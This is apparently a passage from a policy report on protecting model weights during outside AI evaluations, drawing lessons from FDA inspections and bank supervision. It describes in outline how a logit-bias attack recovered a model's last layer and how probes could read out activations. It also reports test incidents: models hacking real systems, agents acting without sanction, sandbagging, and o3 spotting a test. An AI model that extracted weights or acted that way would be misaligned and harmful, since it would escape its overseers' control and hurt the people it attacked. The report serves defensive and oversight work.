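The attack relies on the shape of a language model's last layer, which turns a list of h activations into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, often tens of thousands of tokens against a few thousand activations, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same h basic patterns. Someone who collects more than h lists will find that each new list is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of lists at which this starts reveals h. A standard matrix calculation on the lists then gives the layer's weights, except for an unknown mixing of the h activations.

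OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used the bonus to push four chosen tokens at a time into the top five, compared each one's score with that of a fifth token, and subtracted the bonus. They repeated this across the vocabulary to recover the full list of scores.

| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
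|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the two larger models, to protect those models' weights. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence Carlini and colleagues proposed was to stop customers from using the bonus and log-probabilities in the same query, because combining them made the attack ten times cheaper.

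An evaluator who can see complete scores would not need the bonus. In the trillion-parameter example, slightly more than 16,384 lists of scores would be enough. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer would have 1.6 billion weights, or about 0.16% of the model. Anyone who obtained them would learn the model's width but could not run the model with them alone.

### How far later attacks have got

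Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer. They also explained why older methods for copying whole networks did not work on commercial language models. Those models accept only tokens as input, not arbitrary numbers, and return rounded outputs. They are also far larger than any network copied before and contain components that the older methods could not handle.

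Researchers have since removed some of these obstacles. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that language models repeat layer after layer. The largest block had just over a million parameters. The attacker knew each block's design and chose its inputs, but saw only the output for the last token. Even when the block used the coarse 16-bit numbers common in real models, the recovered copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%.

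These were artificial blocks, about a million times smaller than the model in the example, and the attacker could feed in any list of numbers. An ordinary customer can't do that, but an evaluator who is allowed to change activations to steer the model can come close. Steering while reading raw activations from the next layer is therefore riskier than either operation alone. An owner can avoid this combination by allowing steering but returning only the model's text.

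The attack also needs a lot of data. At the largest size, Zheng and colleagues used at least 0.26 queries per parameter, and each query returned 256 numbers. That is more than 60 numbers for every parameter recovered. A cap on total output small enough to protect the weights would therefore stop the attack long before it finished.

### What can leave and what should stay

The following table applies these results to the trillion-parameter model and a million tokens of test material.

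| Item | Approximate size | Can it leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics and test scores | Under 1 MB | Yes |
| A linear probe for one layer | 33 kilobytes | Yes |
| One probe score per token | 2 MB | Yes, with a limit on the number of probes |
| Model's written answers | 4 MB | Yes, as far as the weights are concerned |
| Raw activations or input gradients, one layer | 33 GB | No |
| Complete scores for every vocabulary token | 200 GB | No |
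| A fine-tuned version of the model | 1 TB | No |

The number of probes matters because a probe with a weight of 1 on one activation and 0 on all the others returns that activation unchanged. Someone who submits 16,384 such probes, one for each activation in the layer, can read the whole layer from the scores. The owner can prevent this by limiting how many probes the evaluator runs and rounding the scores.

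Sparse autoencoders should usually stay too, because they are large. One with 16 features for each activation would have 8.6 billion weights and take up 17 GB, more than the most compressed copy of the model.

The other things an owner may want to protect can be sensitive even when their files are small. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards fits in a few kilobytes, and a fine-tuned model's answers may contain dangerous instructions, so both need secure storage wherever they go. Know-how can leak through a glance at a screen. To protect it, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends compartmentalisation, which means splitting up sensitive information so that few people see all of it. An evaluator who runs probes, for instance, rarely needs to know how the company generated its training data.

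### Evaluators as temporary insiders

RAND's report on protecting model weights draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal the weights, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. The experts disagreed about many of the more exotic attacks but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

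An evaluator with white-box access has an insider's access for a few weeks. SL2 does not cover insiders, so SL3 looks like the minimum for such an evaluation. At SL3, even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, which an intruder cannot remove even after taking over the software.

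A company that meets SL3 for its own researchers has already built much of what an outside evaluator needs. It can give the evaluator the same restricted software, through an account that expires automatically and logs every operation. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. That is an outsider's estimate, and SL3 isn't meant to stop a determined government.

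### Weaknesses on the evaluator's side

In the summer of 2026, several disclosures about tests of hacking ability showed that evaluators' own systems can fail. Companies had turned off some of their models' usual safeguards for these tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems from a test environment built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website from an Irregular environment.

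In a separate test, AISI deliberately allowed agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some aimed at real people. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers three days after the activity began and contained it within about an hour.

None of these disclosures describes a theft of weights, and Anthropic's test infrastructure had no connection to its sensitive internal systems. But the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, which suggests that the 1% daily chance of detection used in the estimate above may not be too pessimistic. At 1 GB a day, seven months is long enough to copy the 144 GB. The calculation should give little weight to monitoring that nobody has tested.

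Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new conditions, which it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's interface, and the evaluator must check this before every evaluation. The evaluator must also tell the model what is off limits and monitor each run live, with a system that can stop it. Anthropic had already cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

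OpenAI promised to review its terms for outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access and who must report an incident to whom. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring.

These conditions are mainly meant to protect the public from the model, but a closed network and live monitoring also protect the weights. They should not hinder white-box evaluators much, because probing, steering and fine-tuning rarely need the internet.

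### Has an evaluator ever leaked a model?

There appears to be no public case of an evaluator leaking a model's weights. The nearest examples involve other people who received copies. In 2023, Meta gave researchers and partners its LLaMA model, and the weights appeared on a public forum about a week after the announcement. In January 2024, a model leaked after the French company Mistral had shared it with a few other companies. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish discuss both cases in an essay on security at AI companies. They note that neither involved access for an audit, but treat them as relevant because an auditor who holds the weights could leak them in the same way.

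People have also misused outside access without copying a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor.

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. The lack of known leaks is only weak evidence for that view, because hardly any evaluators have had the chance to leak a closed model's weights.

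## Inspecting at the owner's site, as medicines regulators do

If the weights have to stay with their owner, the evaluator must work where the weights are. Medicines regulators do something similar. The FDA already has a drug's recipe, but it sends inspectors to check that the factory follows it. They stay for days or weeks, copy records and take samples.

### One inspection from start to finish

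Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lets the FDA inspect drug factories. An FDA employee who shows credentials and hands over a written notice may enter at reasonable times and inspect the factory "within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner". The agency rarely needs a court warrant. Fleder, who directed consumer litigation at the Justice Department, wrote that the FDA sought warrants for only twelve of its more than 20,000 inspections in fiscal year 1988.

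The inspector delivers the written notice on arrival. The FDA usually gives no warning before a routine inspection of a U.S. drug factory, or before one prompted by a complaint. It does call ahead before inspecting a factory named in a new drug application, so that the right records and staff will be there.

Inside, the inspector may look at anything that bears on whether the drugs comply with the law, including records, processes and controls, even when these contain manufacturing secrets. Section 704 exempts financial data, prices, most sales and personnel data, and research data, except for research that drug companies must already report to the FDA or open to inspection.

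The inspector may also copy records. According to the FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing* (2024), a company may be unlawfully limiting an inspection if it deletes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or locks the file so that the inspector can't sort it. The agency takes the same view of companies that resist photography. Section 704 does not mention photographs, so the position on photography is the FDA's own reading of its powers, given in non-binding guidance.

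Inspectors can take samples of raw materials, half-finished batches and finished tablets, and must leave a receipt. Before leaving, they must also give the company a written report of any conditions that suggest contamination or a danger to health. In practice they do this on Form 483, a list of observations that also covers other breaches of manufacturing rules.

The FDA issues Form 483 before it reaches a final decision. The company normally has 15 business days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its answer before deciding on a warning letter. A useful reply explains what caused each problem, which other batches it may have affected, and when the company will fix it. The FDA then puts the inspection into one of three categories: no action, voluntary action (the company should fix the problems itself) or official action (the problems are serious enough for the regulator to step in).

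Official action often starts with a public warning letter. The FDA can also stop a foreign factory's products at the border through an import alert, ask a court to order changes, or refer the case for prosecution. A bad inspection can also delay new products. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* looked at nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 that required a factory check. The agency turned down 12% of them, at least temporarily, because of concerns about a factory. More than half of those concerns involved factories that already had a serious inspection result, or a likely one, before the company applied.

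### Refusing an inspection counts as a violation

A company with something to hide might prefer the penalty for refusing an inspection to the penalty for what the inspector would find. Congress addressed this in 2012 by making a drug legally "adulterated", and therefore illegal to sell, if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let the inspector in. This applies even if the drug has no chemical defect.

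The FDA gives examples of what can count as delaying, limiting or denying an inspection. A company might leave the inspector in a conference room without the necessary documents, stop production for the length of the visit, or send its staff home and claim that it isn't making anything. A company can defend its conduct with a reasonable explanation. For example, it may require an inspector to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area, or need extra time to translate records or fetch them from storage.

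The rule covers requests for records as well as visits, and the FDA still has to enforce it. In November 2026, RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation, reported that the FDA had sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients (*FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*). RAPS also reported that the FDA had warned a Brazilian company earlier that year for not answering a request (*FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*).

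### How drug master files keep a recipe from customers

If the tablet maker buys its active ingredient from a supplier with a secret process, the drug master file works like this:

1. The supplier sends the FDA a file describing its process, its tests and the impurities it finds. The FDA gives the file a number but does not approve or reject it on its own.
2. The supplier sends the FDA a letter of authorization, which names the tablet maker and the information that the FDA may consult on its behalf. The tablet maker gets a copy of the letter but not the file.
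3. The tablet maker includes the letter in its own drug application.
4. An FDA reviewer reads the file and decides whether the ingredient is good enough for these tablets. Inspectors may also visit the supplier's factory.
5. If the reviewer finds a problem, the FDA explains it to the supplier. It tells the tablet maker only that the file has deficiencies.

If the supplier later changes its process, it must tell the customers who rely on the file, because they may have to update their own applications.

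AI companies often have a similar relationship. A hospital-software company might build a product on another company's model without knowing how the developer trained it. An evaluator could read the developer's training records and internal test reports, judge whether the model suits the product, and give the software company only the conclusion. This would work for documents but is a poor way to handle weights, because the evaluator would hold a full copy of them, as the FDA does of everything in the file.

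### What binds the people who see the secrets

The Trade Secrets Act covers all federal staff, and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds its own ban. Anyone who learns a secret manufacturing method through an inspection may not use it for their own advantage, or reveal it outside the responsible government department except to a court in a case under that Act. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, and a second offence or an intent to defraud raises the maximum to three years.

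Companies have limited civil remedies when an agency decides to release their information. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself, but can ask a court to review the agency's decision. Review helps only if the company hears about the release in time, so FDA rules provide for notice when someone requests records that a company has marked as confidential.

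If the government discloses a trade secret that it had explicitly promised to protect, it may owe the company compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution.

Most AI evaluators are not government employees, so the rules for private inspectors may be a closer precedent. Section 704 allows the FDA to accredit private inspectors for factories that make certain medical devices. These inspectors must have no financial ties to manufacturers and must keep what they learn confidential. Every year they must publish how well they and their staff followed conflict-of-interest rules, and the FDA audits their work. But the factory's owner can choose an inspector from the FDA's list, which gives inspectors a reason to be lenient.

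### How often inspectors come

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, counted drug inspections before and after the COVID-19 pandemic:

| Fiscal year | In the United States | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 694 | 977 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 376 | 374 | 750 |
| 2021 | 306 | 59 | 365 |
| 2022 | 487 | 276 | 763 |
| 2023 | 444 | 621 | 1,065 |

For later years, the FDA gives a narrower count that excludes inspections made to decide on new applications. That count rose from 972 in fiscal year 2024 to 1,248 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase was in the United States, where inspections rose from 432 to 702, and inspections abroad rose from 540 to 546. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists another 156 inspections in 2025 that supported decisions on applications.

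The FDA's catalogue lists 5,953 sites that make human drugs for the U.S. market. The agency does 1,248 inspections a year, enough to visit each site about once every five years. It gives priority to the riskiest sites, so some low-risk factories wait much longer. The pandemic also left a backlog of sites that inspectors had never visited or had not visited for five years.

The main limit is staff. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 drug investigators and lost as many. Investigators blamed the departures on travel, pay, workload and poor training. By June 2024, seven of the nine investigator posts in its China office and four of the seven in India were vacant. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) gave a preliminary count of 210 investigators for human and animal drugs in October 2025, including 20 who specialised in foreign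 inspections. The wider agency lost many people in 2025 through layoffs and early retirement, and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

### Announced and unannounced visits

The FDA has traditionally given foreign factories much more warning of inspections than American ones, up to 12 weeks according to the law firm Cooley's alert *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Inspectors need time to arrange visas, translators and safe transport. But RAPS reported that a GAO official told Congress the warning also gives factories time to fix problems before inspectors arrive, making them less likely to see normal operations.

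The inspection results don't show how much advance notice matters. In fiscal year 2025, 8% of inspections in China ended in the most serious category, compared with 21.6% in the United States. Advance notice might explain the gap, but so might better factories or a different choice of sites. In India, where the FDA also announced most visits in the past, the figure was about 18%, the same as the world average.

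The FDA began a proper test of short-notice inspections in India and China in March 2022. It plans about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and about 250 with 72 hours' notice or less, and will compare the findings. For safety, the agency now sends two investigators on each unannounced visit instead of one, and one team found that the factory had gone out of business. Progress has been slow, and the pilot was only about 61% complete by October 2025. The FDA had already announced in May 2025 that it would make more unannounced visits abroad, and it made more of them in India and China in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

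Another weakness is that FDA investigators abroad have generally relied on the factory to provide the interpreter, so the company under inspection controls the translation of its workers' answers. The FDA has designed a pilot program to use independent interpreters in China but gave priority to the unannounced visits.

### Inspecting from a distance

Section 704 also allows the FDA to request records before a visit or in place of one. The FDA must describe the records it wants and explain why, and the company pays to send them. Before the pandemic, the FDA used this power sparingly, for example to check ten factories in places with travel warnings. When travel stopped, it relied much more on records, and added live video and screen-sharing.

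GAO reported in 2024 that the FDA planned to use remote assessments mostly in targeted cases, but they remain common in decisions on new drugs. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA reviewed records remotely 141 times for these decisions, more than in any year since 2021, and sent 74% of the requests abroad. It also used 69 inspection reports from trusted European regulators. The FDA's compliance guide, revised in mid-2026, sets out when such alternatives can replace a visit, according to RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections*.

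Records alone can reveal a serious problem, and some remote reviews during the pandemic led to import alerts. But the reviewer sees only what the company sends. If the company has invented the records, a remote review may confirm only that the numbers are consistent.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, once India's largest drug company, sold cheap generic drugs in the United States and many other countries. The FDA inspected its factories and approved its products without discovering that much of the data behind them was false.

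In 2004, World Health Organization inspectors found problems in tests that a contract laboratory had run on Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. Rajinder Kumar, the company's new head of research, asked one of his managers, Dinesh Thakur, to find out how far the problem went. Thakur's team compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators with the records at its own sites. The journalist Katherine Eban later reported in *Fortune* that Kumar's presentation to directors described fabricated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. Kumar soon resigned, and Thakur left in April 2005.

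In August 2005, Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name. He supplied internal documents and explained where to look. Earlier inspectors had lacked this help, and an inspector who has a few days to review thousands of pages has little reason to doubt a complete set of results.

Stability tests, which measure how long a drug keeps, are a good example. A company stores samples and tests them at set intervals, often months apart. Ranbaxy later admitted that it had run some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported. In other cases it had tested samples from several intervals on the same day or within a few days of each other. The finished table of results would have looked normal, and only the original laboratory records showed when the company had run the tests.

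Even with a well-informed source, the case took years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur contacts the FDA |
| February 2006 | The FDA inspects the factory at Paonta Sahib |
| June 2006 | The FDA sends a warning letter |
| February 2007 | Federal agents search Ranbaxy's offices in New Jersey |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocks more than 30 drugs from two factories |
| February 2009 | The FDA stops reviewing applications that rely on data from Paonta Sahib, citing falsified data |
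| January 2012 | Ranbaxy accepts a court-supervised agreement to fix its factories and data |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's U.S. subsidiary pleads guilty to seven felonies |

The import ban came more than three years after the tip, and the guilty plea almost eight years after it. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in fines, forfeiture and civil claims, and Thakur received about $48.6 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

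Two details in the Justice Department's announcement of the plea matter for designing inspections. In 2003 and 2005, consultants told Ranbaxy about manufacturing violations at two of its factories, so people inside the company knew about serious problems before the FDA did. The false dates Ranbaxy admitted to were in reports it filed in 2006 and 2007, so at least some of the lying continued after the FDA had started investigating.

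The problem persists. In June 2026, the FDA warned that outside test facilities were falsifying drug data, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

### What a short visit could check at an AI company

An evaluator who spent a week at an AI company, with the right to see and copy original records, could check much of what the company reports about its model.

The evaluator would first have to confirm which model is on the server. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. If the company recorded the hash of its weights when it ran its safety tests, the evaluator can hash the weights on the server and compare the two. Hashing the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 17 minutes at 1 GB a second. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but not that customers are using those files, so the evaluator should also trace how the company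 loads them into its public service.

The next job is to check the company's own test results. Ranbaxy's case suggests asking for the original logs, with times, and not for a spreadsheet that someone has prepared. The evaluator doesn't have to read them all. If a company has falsified a share f of its test runs, and the evaluator picks n runs at random and can recognise a false one, then:

chance of finding at least one false run = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

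If 5% of the runs are false, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The calculation fails if the company chooses the runs. It also fails if the logs are convincing forgeries, so the evaluator should repeat some of the tests on the same model.

Drug inspectors take samples of tablets. The closest equivalent for a model is a set of transcripts and test scores, which the evaluator can take away under the limits described earlier.

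Unannounced visits are less useful for testing AI models than for inspecting factories. A company can switch one model for another in minutes, so even 72 hours' notice leaves ample time to do it, and a hash recorded in advance offers better protection than surprise. The company also needs notice to set aside computers for white-box tests. Unannounced visits make more sense for security checks, because the evaluator wants to see who can normally access the weights and whether the limits on outgoing data are switched on.

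White-box tests vary in how well they fit into a week. The answers below are estimates, because almost all the published tests used open models:

| Task | Possible in a week? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check the identity of the weights | Yes | Computing a hash takes minutes |
| Check internal test results | Yes | A random sample is enough |
| Test the limit on outgoing data | Yes | The evaluator can try to send out a dummy file |
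| Run an existing probe | Yes | The probe only needs activations from one layer |
| Compare checkpoints | Partly | The evaluator can ask prepared questions but has little time to follow up |
| Fine-tune to bring out hidden abilities | Partly | Each ability needs its own examples, so a week may cover only a few |
| Train a sparse autoencoder | Probably not | Training needs a lot of activations and computing time |
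| Investigate suspected sandbagging | No | The evaluator has to form and test several explanations |

The last row has the best evidence. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest, the blue team misjudged most of the models it examined even with 240 person-hours, equal to three people working full-time for two weeks.

Some of the FDA's rules would be worth copying into an evaluator's contract. An unexplained refusal or delay could count as a failed test and appear as one in the final report. The evaluator should bring someone who can operate the company's tools, because relying on the company's engineers to run every test is much like an inspector relying on the factory's interpreter. Thakur resigned before reporting what he knew, and other employees may not be willing to do that, so staff should also have a private way to contact the evaluator.

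The exemption for research data would need to be narrower for AI companies, because their saved checkpoints and internal safety tests are research data, and an evaluator can't do much without them. A week would also be too short to make full use of them. An evaluator who wants to follow a model through training, or pursue an odd result for a month, needs to be based at the company, as resident bank examiners are at banks.

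## Keeping examiners inside the firm, as bank supervisors do

Large banks depend on models to estimate which borrowers will default and how much their trades could lose. Two groups check these models, and people discussing AI oversight tend to treat the two groups as one.

Bank supervisors examine the bank, including its models, and the law entitles them to see almost anything they ask for. The bank also checks each model before relying on it, a step called validation. If it bought the model, it may have to do this without seeing the code. An evaluator at an AI company would like a supervisor's access but, without a legal right to it, usually starts with something closer to the access a bank has to a model it bought.

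### A resident examiner's work

A single statute lets the OCC's resident examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Examiners don't need to suspect wrongdoing before they ask for a record. Anyone who corruptly obstructs a bank examination faces up to five years in prison.

Most of the work is routine. Resident examiners read the same risk reports as the bank's managers, meet the people who run each business, and ask about changes. Several times a year the team examines one subject in depth, such as the models behind credit-card lending, often with specialists from the agency's head office. It then sends the bank its conclusions. It labels a serious problem a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to fix by a deadline. If the bank doesn't, the agency can move on to formal orders and fines.

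There is some good evidence that examiners' presence changes what banks do. In 1983, the agency that supervised savings banks in part of the southern United States moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the staff stayed behind. In a 2021 study, the economists Kandrac and Schlusche found that savings banks in the region took more risks than similar ones elsewhere while examinations were scarce. This finding is about how often examiners visit, though, and doesn't show that they need to be based permanently at the bank.

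### Who may reveal what

The Trade Secrets Act applies to bank examiners as it does to drug inspectors, but bank supervision also restricts what the bank can disclose. Examination reports, ratings and related letters are "confidential supervisory information", which belongs to the regulator even when the bank holds a copy. The bank may show it to its directors and staff, and to its lawyers and auditors when they need it, but must get permission to show it to almost anyone else.

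This rule stops a bank from advertising a good rating or quoting only the favorable parts of a report. It also hides warnings from depositors and investors, who usually learn of a problem only if the regulator issues a formal order. It would be a poor rule for AI models, since outsiders often want an evaluation because they can't judge the company's own safety claims. A narrower rule could bar the company from quoting the evaluator selectively but still let the evaluator publish.

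A company can normally keep its lawyers' advice out of court, but it may lose this privilege if it shows the advice to an outsider. A bank might therefore refuse to give examiners its lawyers' investigation of a failed model, for fear that customers suing the bank could then obtain it. In 2006, Congress allowed banks to give privileged papers to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else.

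The law doesn't settle whether examiners can insist on seeing such papers. In *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), SIFMA, a trade association for banks and securities firms, maintains that they can't, while the banking agencies have long claimed that they can. A private AI evaluator has neither the claimed power nor the statutory protection, so an AI company's lawyers have good reason to withhold their account of an incident. The evaluator can reasonably ask for the underlying logs instead, since logs don't become legal advice just because a lawyer has read them.

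### When the supervisor's own copies leaked

Examiners who work at the bank still send a lot of material back to their agency. In February 2025, the OCC discovered that intruders had been reading its email. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had access to about 150,000 messages, going back to 2023, and that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by sharing less with the OCC electronically.

More than a year after the OCC notified Congress, the agencies promised banks a new approach, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). It is set out in the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) (the FDIC is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits). The process has four steps:

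1. The bank tells examiners which requested documents it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams or detailed results of attempts to break into its systems.
2. Examiners discuss the request with the bank and decide whether they agree.
3. If they do, they can read the material on site or on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary.
4. If they later decide that the agency needs a copy for its records, they can take one with their superiors' approval.

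The last step prevents the bank from making the final decision. When the federal bank regulatory agencies (2026) announced the approach, they stressed that they would have access to the information at all times during an examination.

Banks got less of what they asked for on breach reporting. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, pointed out that a formal rule requires banks to report a serious breach to regulators within 36 hours, while regulators have promised, in an unenforceable memo, to report their own within 72 hours.

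SIFMA wants banks to go further and use what it calls firm-controlled access for most sensitive data, including AI models and their validation records. Examiners would read documents in a bank-run application that logs every view and can block downloads. An AI company could offer something similar for internal test reports and training records. This would do little for the weights, because an evaluator learns almost nothing from looking at billions of numbers and has to run tests on the model.

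Some of SIFMA's other proposals would weaken an examination. It recommends screenshots in place of editable files, whereas the FDA treats even a locked spreadsheet as a possible violation. It also wants banks to describe security matters orally "wherever possible" and to withhold the results of simulated attacks. Those results are a bank's evidence that its defences work, and an examiner given only a spoken summary has nothing to check. A briefing would not have exposed Ranbaxy's false stability tests, which came to light in original records.

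### The European Central Bank's review of 200 models

The largest examination of banks' models took place in Europe, where the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the biggest banks in the euro area. Many of these banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses.

Under the rules, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has €100 million of loans with a weight of 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are €50 million and, at the basic requirement of 8%, it needs €4 million of capital. If its own model puts the weight at 30%, it needs only €2.4 million. The bank therefore gains from an optimistic model, and two banks with similar loans can have quite different requirements.

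The ECB began its Targeted Review of Internal Models in 2016 to find out how much of this variation was justified. Teams from the ECB and national supervisors, with outside consultants, investigated models on site at the banks. They covered models of credit risk, trading losses, and losses when a trading partner fails to pay. All the teams used the same method, and the ECB compared their findings across banks so that banks with the same fault would get the same verdict. Banks then received binding decisions with deadlines. Some had to hold extra capital until they fixed a model.

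The ECB reported the results in April 2021. It had carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,800 findings. The corrections raised risk-weighted assets under the models by about 12%, or €275 billion, which means roughly €22 billion more capital at the 8% rate. The ECB let the banks keep using their models once they had made the corrections.

The number of findings isn't very informative by itself, because a gap in the paperwork counts the same as a serious error. The €275 billion is better evidence, although it shows only that supervisors thought the models were too optimistic, not that the new figures are right. Supervisors had approved these models before the review started, so a dedicated team with a common method found a good deal that day-to-day supervision had missed. This is a reason to supplement resident examiners with special investigations.

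### How a bank checks a model

In the United States, supervisors leave most of the detailed checking to the bank and then examine how well it did. From 2011, banks followed SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that the OCC also issued. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, issued jointly with the OCC and FDIC.

Both documents rest on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can get the model changed. According to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, these people need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. A skilled validator whose pay depends on the trader who uses the model lacks independence, and an outside consultant whose reports nobody reads lacks standing.

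Validation starts with conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. The validator looks at the model's assumptions, the choice of data and the tests its developers ran. For models that can't practically be checked against theory, SR 26-2 accepts measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models instead.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened later. A common measure of trading risk, value at risk, is easy to test this way. If a model puts a bank's one-day value at risk at $10 million with 99% confidence, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Over a year of 250 trading days:

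expected number of larger losses = 250 × 0.01 = 2.5

International banking rules treat five or more such days in a year as a warning, and ten or more as a strong sign that the model is wrong.

In ongoing monitoring, banks repeat these checks while the model is in use, because a model fitted to one set of customers or market conditions can fail in another. If a bank finds that a model is becoming less accurate, it can rebuild the model, or correct its output manually until it does.

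### Validating a model without its code

SR 26-2 treats validation as sound practice even when a vendor withholds its code, but gives little detail on how to do it. The more specific SR 11-7 told banks to ask vendors for evidence from the model's development and, where they couldn't see the code, to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models.

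In practice, a validator can replace much of what reading the code would provide:

| What the validator wants to know | How to find out without the code |
|---|---|
| Does the program follow the method described? | Get the vendor's design documents and run cases with known answers |
| Which inputs matter most? | Change one input at a time and record how the output moves |
| Does it suit this bank's customers? | Run it on past customers and compare the estimates with what they did |
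| Are its answers plausible? | Build a simpler model, and investigate the cases where the two disagree |
| Has the vendor changed it? | Repeat a fixed set of cases after every update |

For example, a validator might give a credit model the same applicant twice, with debts of $20,000 and then $30,000. If the estimated chance of default falls, either the model is faulty or it uses debt in a way the vendor hasn't explained. The bank can ask the vendor about the result without seeing the model's code.

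These are all black-box tests, and they work fairly well for banks because banks can compare a model's predictions with what happens. Borrowers repay or default, and a year of trading gives 250 daily results. An AI evaluator who wants to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon can't wait to see whether it does. A credit model also can't detect a validator's test cases and behave better on them, as o3 did when it classified its situation as a test. The success of vendor validation is therefore weak support for testing AI models the same way.

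SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for ignoring it. Examiners can still act if poor handling of models leads to a violation of law or to what banking law calls an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the handbook OCC examiners had used to review models.

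The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The agencies said they would ask for information on both. The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework for them, which it calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026), following an executive order of October 2026. Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls depends on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can start payments may deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks more generally.

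### Examining the vendor directly

Supervisors can examine a vendor's work even when the bank has accepted the vendor's secrecy. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, if a bank pays another company to perform certain services for it, federal agencies may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The agencies use this power mainly on "core processors", the companies that keep account records and process transactions for many banks at once. They share the resulting reports with the banks that use the service, which, as with a drug master file, learn the examiners' conclusion without seeing the supplier's method.

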